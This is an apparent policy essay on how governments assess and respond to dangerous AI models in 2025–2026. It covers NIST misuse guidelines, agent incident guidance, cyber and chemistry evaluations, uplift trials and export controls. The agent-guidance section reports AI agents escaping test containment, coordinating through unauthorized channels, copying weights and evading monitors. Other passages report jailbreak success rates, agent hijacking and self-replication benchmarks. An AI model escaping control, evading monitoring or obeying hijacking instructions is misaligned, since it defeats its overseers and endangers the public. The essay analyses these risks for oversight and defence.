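In *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, NIST credits comments from more than 70 experts. The main changes include long appendices on cyber misuse and on chemical and biological misuse, meant to help developers apply the guidelines in areas of high priority for public safety and national security. Nuclear and radiological weapons, which are in the same clause of the order's definition as chemical and biological weapons, have no appendix.

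The cyber appendix advises developers to group attackers by motive and sophistication, and to look for the bottlenecks that now limit each group. Some targets are safe only because attacking them isn't worth a skilled criminal's time, and a model could make those attacks worthwhile. The appendix also advises developers to consider how reliable a model has to be, since an attacker whose target is closely watched may get only one try.

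For chemical and biological weapons, the U.S. AI Safety Institute separates states from three kinds of non-state actor: an organized violent group with some funding, an individual with advanced scientific training, and a lone person or small group with little expertise. It also considers which barriers a model might lower. Technical barriers include a lack of knowledge or laboratory skill. Operational barriers include obtaining equipment and money, and passing the checks that suppliers make on customers. Motivational barriers include the belief that the project is too difficult. A patient, encouraging chatbot might weaken that belief even if its scientific advice were mediocre.

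The same appendix sorts seven kinds of task by the balance between their good and bad uses. This table uses the institute's labels and its examples of access rules.

| Use profile | Kinds of task | Possible access rules |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed dual-use | Bringing together scientific knowledge | Basic identity checks and monitoring |
| High-impact dual-use | Laboratory assistance; laboratory automation; acquiring or making agents; designing agents and testing them by computer | Proof of an institutional affiliation as well, with closer monitoring |
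| Predominantly harmful | Turning agents into weapons; getting around biosecurity controls | Very restricted access, with continuous monitoring |

A product team can build such rules into a service, but it could not do that with the phrase "lowering the barrier of entry". However, the system depends on recognizing the task, and someone planning an attack could ask a series of ordinary questions that each belong in the mixed group. The institute suggests mapping abilities along the route to a weapon instead of looking at tasks separately, which would make such a series easier to spot.

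Companies also know little about who is trying to make such weapons. Under the appendix, government agencies are expected to supply realistic profiles of the attackers, while developers contribute their knowledge of the models. This is sensible, but the guidelines are voluntary, so they don't guarantee that either side will share what it knows.

NIST also revised the guidelines to make them more useful to developers of open models. In 2024, one objective concerned the risks of "model theft". NIST changed it to protection from unauthorized access "if necessary", since developers have little reason to guard weights they are about to publish. In the 2025 draft, NIST suggests that developers offer a model through their own servers and watch how people use it before publishing the weights. The emphasis on marginal risk may also help open developers, who can point to similar models that anyone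 can already download.

Another new section gives suggestions to the rest of the supply chain: cloud providers, sites that host models, companies that build applications, app stores, outside evaluators, academics, government agencies and the public. In the hospital case, the cloud provider would help protect the weights, a hosting site could look for copies altered for criminal use, and hospital staff could report attacks. The developer has the most responsibility because it knows the model best and can act earliest.

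### What commenters wanted

Commenters had different ideas of what the guidelines were for. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American digital rights group, objected that they left out harms such as deliberate discrimination. The 2024 draft had explicitly excluded discrimination, bias and hallucination, and referred developers to NIST's other guidance. CDT had a good point, since a landlord who uses a model to turn away tenants of one religion is misusing it on purpose, whereas hallucination is a fault in the model. In 2025 the institute removed the explicit exclusion but did not add discrimination to its examples of misuse, and it again referred developers to other guidance for risks outside the guidelines' scope.

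The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organization founded in Oxford, commented on risk management, on which the two drafts differ sharply. In the 2024 draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute asked each developer to set a threshold of unacceptable risk for every threat profile. In the 2025 draft, it asks developers to match safeguards to expected abilities, taking account of their own tolerance for risk. NIST did not explain the change in its announcement. Matching safeguards is easier because a developer can do it without quantifying an uncertain risk, but it also makes it easier to go ahead with a dangerous model by adding another filter. The institute still advises changing or delaying a deployment if the developer cannot manage the risk adequately, and it lists stopping development as an option.

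The Institute for Security and Technology focused its comments on the AI lifecycle, from collecting data to monitoring the finished product. The 2025 draft includes a diagram that assigns each objective to stages of that cycle. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that generally favours light regulation, distinguished predictable risks from those that depend on context. A developer can foresee that people will ask its model for malicious software, but it may not know that a customer will connect the model to a hospital's appointment system. In the new supply-chain section, NIST partly addresses this concern by asking the companies that adapt and deploy models to manage the risks of their own products. NIST thanked the commenters as a group, so some of the changes that match their requests may have had other causes.

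### A draft without a final version

The institute published the second draft of AI 800-1 on 15 January 2025. President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 five days later, and the comment period closed on 15 March. As of early December 2026, NIST lists no final version among the centre's announcements, so the document still appears to be a draft. The rescission did not necessarily end the work, because the draft also cites the National AI Initiative Act, which is still law.

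NIST has since published narrower documents, including one on the statistics of model evaluations and another on monitoring models after release. In November 2026 it requested comments on a draft about measuring uplift, which it announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). These documents may make the individual steps more reliable, but none announced so far replaces AI 800-1 as a general method for going from a named danger to a decision about release.

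### Guidance for agents in training and testing

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which NIST, NSA and CISA issued in October 2026, covers a kind of danger that AI 800-1 left out, in which an agent causes trouble by acting without instructions. The agencies wrote it mainly for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. Hale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, adds that it especially concerns unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards. Under the new guidance, testing can itself be dangerous, whereas AI 800-1 treats it as a way to find dangers before release.

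The agencies recommend ten practices in five stages:

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | Build technical controls; make staff and the organization ready to respond |
| Detect | Monitor for unexpected activity; check and protect the monitors themselves |
| Respond | Collect, keep and analyse evidence; limit and shut down the activity |
| Recover | Verify and strengthen containment before restarting agents |
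| Report | Coordinate with those affected; notify the government; share information publicly |

The agencies' advice on preparation shows what they expect agents to do. They tell developers to assume that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". An agent may also try to communicate with other agents through unauthorized channels, leave something behind that persists after a test, copy model weights or run a model unmonitored. Developers should therefore give each agent only the access it needs, discard the computers after one use where possible, pass any network traffic through a monitored gateway, and state the limits of the task clearly. They can take these precautions without deciding whether the agent is malicious or merely persistent.

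These measures closely match the summer's failures. Restricting communication between agents would have made it harder for OpenAI's agents to organize through an improvised message board. A check of outside connections should have found the one left open in Anthropic's tests. But a list of permitted connections might not have stopped OpenAI's models, because they escaped through the one service they were allowed to use. A developer who assumed agents would find a flaw in that service would have put another barrier behind it.

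Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reports that many researchers at the companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened over the summer. Johnson also cites Chris Painter, METR's president, who told Congress in October that companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor their models during tests because there is too much data for people to read. The agencies warn against relying on AI monitors alone. That is probably right, but human reviewers can check only a small sample, so barriers that work without monitoring have to provide much of the protection.

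The other dispute is about who should do the checking. The guidance calls for independent outside auditors. According to Johnson, critics say that Anthropic and OpenAI depend too heavily on a few small research groups, such as METR and Redwood Research, and ask why they don't hire established cybersecurity firms. Those firms know more about intrusions, but the research groups know more about how models behave, and a serious escape requires both kinds of expertise. The guidance also recommends that senior executives take part in decisions to pause or restart a project, after hearing about the risks.

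NIST, NSA and CISA link many of the practices to NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a general guide that many security teams already use. This should make the advice easier to adopt. But the agencies leave severity scores for control incidents to future work, so two companies could follow every practice and still grade the same escape differently.

### Pass marks in China

China's national standard GB/T 45654-2025 is much more exact. It sets basic security requirements for generative AI services and took effect on 1 November 2025. Of its 31 risk categories, eight concern content that violates "core socialist values", nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial violations and seven concern other people's rights. The remaining two cover inaccurate or unreliable answers in services that need high accuracy and reliability, such as medical advice.

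A provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 categories. It tests the model on at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. In separate tests, the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer. The provider may not use a source of training data if more than 5% of the material sampled from it is illegal or harmful.

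The standard is formally a recommendation, but it lets providers tell whether they have passed, which AI 800-1 does not do for developers. The limit on unnecessary refusals is also a good idea, because a model that refused everything would otherwise look perfectly safe. The list includes discrimination, but as a fault in the model's answers rather than as something a user might do on purpose, which is how CDT wanted it treated.

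Pass marks suit offensive content better than weapons or cyberattacks. A model can give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and still pass. Because the mark applies to the whole sample, the model could fail all 50 questions about one risk and pass if it did well on the rest. That may be tolerable for rude or biased remarks, but one correct answer about a weapon could cause a disaster. The test also scores answers one at a time, without simulating an attacker, chaining tasks together or comparing the model with other tools. If the gang in the hospital example asked a model to summarize a hospital's public staff directory, that request would probably count in the Chinese test as one the model should answer.

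## How government testers measure each category

Guidelines can help a developer decide what to test. Government testers must then test whether a particular model can break into a network, help a novice develop a weapon, or escape its operators' control. The quality of their evidence differs greatly between these dangers.

### The joint test of Kimi K3

On 23 July 2026, the British and American institutes published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. The Chinese company Moonshot AI had released Kimi K3 a week earlier and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The assessment's timing let defenders read the results before criminals could download the model.

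The first test was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. Testers give the model a known software flaw to try to turn into a working attack, or exploit. The benchmark has 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. A model gets credit for each stage it reaches, starting with simple ones such as crashing the program. The most serious stage is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target.

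The second test, "The Last Ones", is a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks. It has about 20 machines, and a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and works alone, with a limit of 100 million tokens.

Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the most cyber-capable open-weight model in June and scored 24%. But Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, while the leading models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. On the simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the leading US models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven of ten.

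For classification, the one complete attack in ten attempts matters more than the averages. UK AISI and CAISI conclude from it that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. An attacker can also retry, and if each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, 22 attempts would give about a 90% chance of at least one success. However, ten attempts are too few to establish the rate, since a standard 95% confidence interval extends from less than 1% to about 45%.

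The range is also easier than most real targets. It has no defenders or defensive software, a model is not penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers deliberately left a route through the network. The range may be quite similar to the network of a small clinic that nobody monitors at night, but not to that of a large bank. The test therefore supports classifying Kimi K3 as a danger to weakly defended networks, but it is poor evidence about attacks on well-protected infrastructure.

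The institutes switched off the closed American models' safeguards to measure their maximum capabilities. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. This allows a fair comparison of abilities, but the ranking does not measure danger to the public, because ordinary customers of the American models get versions with the safeguards on.

To compare models over time, the institutes combine results from many tasks into one score. Their method is inspired by item response theory, which exam boards use to compare candidates who have sat different papers. On this scale, 400 more points means ten times the odds of solving a task. If one model has a 50% chance of solving a task, a model 400 points higher has about a 91% chance. Kimi K3's overall score is less certain than the others because it comes from ExploitBench alone. The scale doesn't define a score at which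 a model becomes dangerous, so officials still need something like the simulated attack to interpret it.

### Danger and delay in tests of Chinese models

CAISI publishes evaluations of Chinese models under a directive in the 2025 AI Action Plan. Some results show that a model can do something dangerous, while others show only that it trails American models. Officials who confuse the two may underestimate the danger of a model that trails its rivals but is still capable enough to be used in an attack on a hospital.

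The most worrying recent results concern GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August 2026 and then made available for download. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an analysis by Anthropic staff, reports that CAISI found it in September to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model. The security firm Irregular tested it on 13 multi-stage attack scenarios, and it completed three at least once (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026). This was Irregular's best result for an openly available model, though GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that its ability to develop attack code was more than double its predecessor's, according to a news report in 日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

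Fasano and colleagues also found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but did not work on Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so this comparison deserves some caution. The comparison also matters less than the findings on ability, because anyone who downloads the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing. The evidence on ability is more persuasive because it comes from several testers, two of them government bodies, using different tasks.

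CAISI's evaluation of an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, is an example of a result that shows only a lag. In late 2025 CAISI gave the model two sets of hacking tasks. It solved 50.5% of CVE-Bench, against 65.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 66.7% for Anthropic's Opus 4. It solved 40% of Cybench, against 73.5% for GPT-5 and 46.9% for Opus 4. These scores rank the models but don't show whether a model that solves half the tasks could cause serious damage. The ranking also depends on the test. OpenAI's downloadable gpt-oss scored higher than Kimi K2 Thinking on Cybench, with 49.5%, but lower on CVE-Bench, with 42.2%.

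CAISI sometimes gives the lag in months. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the leading American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. That figure covers overall ability, including mathematics and science, so the lag in hacking might be longer or shorter. GLM-5.2 lagged less in hacking than it did overall. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) compares the model's overall abilities to those of GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and its cyber abilities to those of Opus 4.6, which was only about four months older.

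Officials can plan around the lag between a leading model and its downloadable equivalent once they know when the leading model first became dangerous. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and describes it as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish by itself. GLM-5.3 followed about four months later, and Anthropic's researchers credit it with strong abilities of the same kind. If that gap were typical, the government could expect a downloadable equivalent about four months after each such advance. One pair of models is a weak basis for a forecast, but even a rough date would help an agency decide which repairs to finish first.

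Safeguard tests measure how often a model complies with malicious requests, rather than how capable it is. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, reported that DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models. For public safety, this finding was more important than the capability gap Commerce Secretary Lutnick emphasized when he said DeepSeek was "trailing far behind". The best American model had solved over 20% more cyber and software engineering tasks than the best DeepSeek model, but a capable model that nearly always refuses may be less useful to a criminal than a weaker one that rarely does.

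| Result | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 completes a simulated attack in 1 of 10 attempts | A cyber threat to small, weakly defended networks |
| GLM-5.3 completes 3 of 13 attack scenarios at least once | A cyber threat, with an uncertain success rate |
| DeepSeek's most secure model answers 94% of malicious requests | Weak safeguards, which are a threat if the answers give real help |
| Agents using the same DeepSeek model are 12 times as likely as American ones to obey an attacker's hidden instructions | A danger mainly to whoever uses the agent |
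| DeepSeek V4 Pro is about eight months behind | A lag only |
| Kimi K2 Thinking scores below GPT-5 and Opus 4 on hacking tasks | A lag only |

CAISI measures how often Chinese models agree with Communist Party talking points, which does not match any federal threat category. It found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of them in Chinese and 7% in English. The closest category is harmful manipulation in the EU Code, but CAISI did not test whether the model's answers persuaded anyone, so the result would be of limited use for classifying a model under the Code.

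### Chemistry questions

For chemical weapons, the most detailed recent public measure is DualChem, a set of 600 questions that CAISI developed with the testing company Scale AI. The questions cover areas such as molecular design and making compounds. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that experts compiled the questions and evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed them. Older chemistry benchmarks mostly used openly harmful requests, whereas DualChem uses realistic questions whose answers could serve legitimate or harmful purposes.

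Scale tested about 30 models on the questions. The models answered roughly half of them correctly, and the best answered about 67% correctly. Models often identified a question as dual-use and answered it anyway. The team found no tendency for models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, contrary to what Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, had expected.

Sehwag told FedScoop that the team wanted to know how much uplift a novice could get. The scores are only indirect evidence of that, because they measure the model by itself. To measure uplift, Scale would have to give the model to novices and compare them with others who had only textbooks and a search engine. The two measurements could differ a lot. If a project depended on five questions, a model that was right 67% of the time would get all five right only about 13% of the time, assuming its errors were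 independent. A trained chemist might notice a wrong answer that a novice would miss, and so could gain more from the same model.

DualChem is better evidence about safeguards. If models answer most of the questions they have flagged as dual-use, developers have not taught them to weigh the risk against the benefit. That would justify asking a developer to improve the model's refusals, but probably not declaring that the model has crossed a chemical weapons threshold.

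### How an uplift study works

*RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues) defines an uplift study as one that measures AI's effects on human performance relative to a status quo. It is usually a randomized trial, like those used to test new medicines.

Researchers first recruit people who resemble the attackers in a threat profile, such as students who know basic biology but have never done the work in question. They randomly assign the participants to two groups, which makes it unlikely that the more skilled people all end up in one group. Both groups get the same harmless task, equipment and time, and both can search the internet, but only one can use the model. Ideally, the graders do not know who was in which group.

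The following numbers are invented. Suppose 100 students take part, with 50 in each group. Ten students without the model succeed (20%), and 20 students with it succeed (40%). The estimated uplift is 20 percentage points. If p is a group's success rate and n is its size, the standard error of the difference is:

√(p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>)/n<sub>1</sub> + p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)/n<sub>2</sub>) = √(0.4 × 0.6/50 + 0.2 × 0.8/50) ≈ 0.089

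Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a margin of about 17.5 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.5 to 37.5 points. The model probably helped, but the researchers cannot tell whether it helped a little or a lot.

That uncertainty matters if a response depends on a threshold. Suppose officials require stronger safeguards when uplift exceeds 10 points. The interval extends well below and well above 10, so the trial does not establish whether uplift exceeds the threshold. With 400 students and the same success rates, the interval would narrow to between 11 and 29 points, and officials could act with some confidence. With only 40 students, it would run from about −8 to 48. A company could then truthfully report "no significant uplift" even though the model might have more than tripled the students' success rate.

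Even a large trial measures the real danger only indirectly, because researchers use harmless tasks that need similar skills. Experts then have to judge the significance of success at those tasks. The comparison group, which works without the model, may still get some AI help, because many search engines now display AI-written answers. If researchers block those answers, they measure uplift over tools that real attackers no longer have to rely on.

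### A laboratory trial and a quicker method

In the summer of 2025 the research group Active Site ran one of the largest trials of this kind in biology. It gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks that together resembled producing a virus from genetic material. Of those who could use AI models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. The formula above gives a difference of about −1.4 points, with an interval from roughly −9 to +6. This rules out a dramatic effect on completing the whole series, but a moderate one remains possible. The participants with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks.

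*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports that RAND and the biosecurity group SecureBio reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the models had frequently given incorrect advice. Tacit knowledge, the practical skill that text may be unable to replace, was therefore not the only barrier.

The difference matters for classification. If a lack of practical skill had been the only obstacle, a better model would have changed little, and officials could have relied on the 2025 result for some time. But if wrong advice was part of the problem, uplift could grow as models improve. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the advice became more accurate between mid-2025 and 2026. This does not prove that novices would now succeed, since they would still have to carry out the advice, but the trial is weak evidence about the models of December 2026.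 A government that relies on such trials has to repeat them, and each one takes months.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that suggests a faster method. Researchers randomly gave participants either Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same AI training program run faster. Participants with Fable 5 matched the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of roughly 1.8 times.

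The pilot compared two models, so it cannot show how much either helps compared with having no model. The method would still be useful elsewhere. Recording people's progress each hour provides more information than recording only whether they finish, particularly if nearly everyone in both groups fails. Comparing a new model with an old one also shows what a release would add, which is close to marginal risk in NIST's misuse guidelines.

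On 24 November 2026 NIST published a draft of *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (SP 2400-801) and asked for comments by 22 February 2027. It follows an earlier draft on tests that computers can run and score automatically. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which announced that draft, said that consistent evaluation practices were "only beginning to emerge". An automated benchmark can test thirty models in a few days, so it makes sense to use it to find the worrying models and run uplift studies only on those.

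A final version of SP 2400-801 could help most by making studies comparable. Two teams can get different results from the same model because one recruited doctoral students and the other undergraduates, or because only one let its comparison group use an older chatbot. Common practices for choosing participants, setting the baseline and reporting uncertainty would let officials compare a company's study with a government one. Until then, an official who reads that a model gives "20 points of uplift" should check what the comparison group was allowed to use.

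### Measuring loss of control

Testers try to measure whether a model could escape its operators and whether it tends to behave in ways that would make escape likely. Ability is easier to measure. In April 2025 the UK AI Security Institute published RepliBench, which divides self-replication into tasks such as obtaining computing power, copying model weights and keeping a copy running. Given ten tries, the best model of the time had more than a 50% chance of succeeding in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. But the institute concluded that models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication, because they still failed at some necessary steps.

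Tendency is harder to test because it varies with the situation. Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests, according to AsiaOne. This might be an early sign of loss of control or just poor performance. An agent that ignores a request to write shorter reports, for example, has not caused a control incident as NIST, NSA and CISA defined the term in October. CAISI's hijacking tests measure something different, because a hijacked agent is following the attacker's instructions.

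A test that finds no dangerous behavior is also hard to interpret. If an agent never tries to disable its monitoring in 100 test runs, the true rate of attempts could still be as high as about 3%. At that rate, if companies ran the agent a million times a day, there would be about 30,000 attempts a day. The agent may also behave differently in use than in testing.

*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a commentary on a federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June 2026, sets out the Institute for Security and Technology's objection about missing metrics. The framework would require companies to evaluate their models for cyber and CBRN dangers, loss of control and progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development. Khan notes that all of these lack agreed evaluation methods, but she considers self-improvement and loss of control the worst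 cases because they have no accepted measurement at all. Some of the terms also have no settled definition, so a duty to monitor what they describe would be unenforceable.

OpenAI proposed that CAISI develop the methods with the companies. Khan accepts that CAISI needs the companies' expertise, but she warns that whoever defines a benchmark also defines what counts as dangerous. A law could look neutral while the companies it regulates decide what it means in practice. She wants CAISI to publish its methods, have independent experts validate them and keep the final say over the wording. She also worries that if Congress overrode state laws before CAISI had working tests, neither state nor federal rules would protect anyone in the meantime.

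Her objection is strong against any rule banning a model for crossing a loss-of-control threshold, but weaker against a duty to run the available tests and report the results, since researchers need many such results to find out which measures predict trouble. The October definition also partly answers her, because investigators now have agreed terms for describing an incident that has happened. They still have no score for predicting, before release, how likely a model is to cause one.

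### The secret cyber threshold

Only a small group knows how NSA's benchmark for covered frontier models works, so outside experts cannot catch errors in its design. Kimi K3's results on ExploitBench, by contrast, are public. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it.

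The federation proposes using federally funded research and development centres, independent organizations that work mainly for the government. The Defense Department would appoint some of them to assess the evaluations. The candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and centres run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. They already have secure buildings, technical staff and experience with the agencies involved. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from AI developers. Government officials with security clearances would still make the final decision.

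NSA has good reasons to keep much of the benchmark secret. If developers know the questions, models can learn the answers without becoming better or worse at hacking. Max Fenkell of Scale made the same point about DualChem, telling FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests. NSA's test may also include unpatched software flaws or reveal how the agency's hackers work. A published threshold could show a hostile state what American officials believe a model must be able to do to be dangerous.

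These reasons apply more to the benchmark's questions than to checking the benchmark. Under the federation's proposal, people with clearances could review the benchmark in secret, so NSA would not have to publish anything. The proposal's main weakness is that the assessors would be less independent of NSA than of the developers. NSA belongs to the Defense Department, which would choose the assessors and already pays for much of their work. Using more than one centre would help, as would letting another department choose one of the centres.

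The federation concedes that outside assessment takes time and money. With only 30 days of early access, a second full test of every model could use up much of the period. The centres probably need only review the benchmark before NSA uses it and recheck a sample of decisions, including some on models that fell just below the threshold. NSA could also publish each covered model's score on a public benchmark such as ExploitBench. Outsiders could not reconstruct the secret threshold from a few scores, but they could see whether the government was treating similar models alike.

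### Access and the TRAINS task force

Testers need a developer's cooperation to measure a closed model properly. With an ordinary account, their results would often reflect how well the filters work more than what the model could do without them. In August 2024 the U.S. AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release and provided for joint safety research. The agreements are voluntary, and CAISI cannot block a release because of its test results.

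Open-weight models are easier to test because testers can download them, but only once everyone else can too. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 before its weights were due to be released, which gave them earlier results, but the way the model was hosted limited them to a small set of cyber tests.

CAISI develops tests with Scale under another type of agreement, called a cooperative research and development agreement, in which a federal laboratory and an outside organization work on a project together. According to FedScoop, the government chose chemistry as the first subject and Scale contributed its experience building evaluations. NIST also lists a research agreement with the nonprofit OpenMined, and a memorandum with the General Services Administration for evaluating models that federal agencies might buy. These agreements do not require any developer to hand over an unreleased model.

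The testers also need knowledge that no AI company has. In November 2024 the Commerce Department set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) task force, chaired by the institute that became CAISI. Its first members came from the Defense Department (including NSA), the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories, Homeland Security (including CISA), and the National Institutes of Health. The task force was to share expertise and test models for dangers in nuclear and radiological security, chemistry and biology, cyber operations, infrastructure and conventional military work.

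Such a body is most useful where AI specialists cannot judge a model's answers. If a model produces a page about nuclear weapons, CAISI's staff may be able to tell that it sounds plausible, but a weapons laboratory can tell whether it is correct and whether it contains classified information. Khan doubts that this kind of cooperation is ready, arguing that the necessary clearances, interagency mechanisms and data-sharing arrangements do not exist in a usable form, and that working out who may see the information could be harder than gathering it.

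OpenAI's June proposal would make CAISI's tests compulsory for the most capable models once the centre had enough expertise. CAISI would still have no power to block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan points out that this rule would be weakest when CAISI was busiest, and suggests giving the centre a limited extension instead of granting permission automatically. A draft House bill implies funding of about $100 million a year. Khan expects most of the money to go on scarce specialists and classified computer systems, since running the tests is comparatively cheap. Because there are only about five leading developers to examine, she thinks government testers might get started faster than a new industry of private assessors.

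## Government responses to dangerous models in 2026

CAISI cannot stop a company from releasing a model, but in June 2026 its parent, the Commerce Department, used export-control law to force Anthropic to withdraw two models that customers were already using. At the time, officials had no agreed test of how much danger was too much, because the secret threshold for covered frontier models was not due until August. That summer they also delayed the general release of an OpenAI model and completed a review framework that they have kept private. They were mainly concerned about cyberattacks throughout, but they never published a finding that either company's models had crossed a threshold.

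### An informal request over Mythos

The White House first intervened after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April and described its skill at building exploits. The intervention concerned how the company deployed the model. According to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, officials had neither the legal authority to block the model nor a concrete threshold for doing so. Anthropic could in theory have refused their request, but its relations with the administration were already poor. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

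In May the Commerce Department signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). The White House cancelled a signing ceremony for an executive order on frontier models hours before it was due to start, reportedly after calls from David Sacks and other technology leaders. According to Lawfare, one objection was a fear that voluntary review would become licensing. Twelve days after the cancellation, Trump signed a version that cut the government's access period from 90 days to 30. Ten days after that, Commerce made two models subject to a licence.

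### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic received an "is-informed" letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, a private notice that a company needs a licence for particular exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce often sends such letters to chip companies about specific Chinese buyers. This one covered every foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched off access for everyone to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which the Brennan Center (2026) describes as the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5.

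The letter did not explain the security concern in any detail. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says officials had described, only verbally, a way around Fable's safeguards that essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration in which the model found a few minor, already known flaws, and said other public models could find them without a workaround. Press reports described a more serious method that unlocked the model's full ability to find unknown flaws and write working exploits. Outsiders cannot settle the disagreement because the government has not published its evidence.

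Anthropic was in effect making a marginal-risk argument that withdrawing Fable protects nobody if other models already give attackers the same help. The company also objected that a rule against narrow jailbreaks would halt nearly every new release, since no developer can prevent all such jailbreaks. Anthropic's argument is good if the demonstration it saw was the whole case against Fable, but it would be much weaker if officials had evidence of a broader method, since attackers could then use abilities that older models lack.

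Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies two legal grounds for the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets Commerce require a licence if an item might reach military-intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

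Neither fits the case well. Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had also concluded that using software remotely, without receiving the underlying technology, was not an export. A bill pending in Congress would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought the department lacked it. The military-intelligence rule names particular countries, but the letter applied equally to a customer's staff in Canada and to anyone in China. A customer with Canadian employees sued, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority.

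The legal category, diversion to foreign spies, therefore did not match the reported danger, which was that anyone who knew the right trick could misuse the model for hacking. A nationality check might help prevent diversion, but it would not stop an American criminal who knew the trick.

On 26 June, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, and Anthropic's own foreign staff, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic said the government had approved a set of American organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The exemption did not cover Fable 5, the version made for the public, so it remained unavailable for longer. Officials were now deciding access by user rather than by model, because a power company, for example, can use a model's hacking skill to repair its own systems.

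Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. In a post quoted by Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he cited an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that Anthropic had added more safeguards. Neither account specifies how good the safeguards had to be, a detail other developers would want to know.

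### GPT-5.6 and the trusted partners

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. Instead, after previewing the model's capabilities for officials, it gave the model to a small group of partners at the government's request. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes the partners as vetted by the federal government, but OpenAI said only that it had shared their participation with the government. OpenAI also said that such a process should not become the long-term default.

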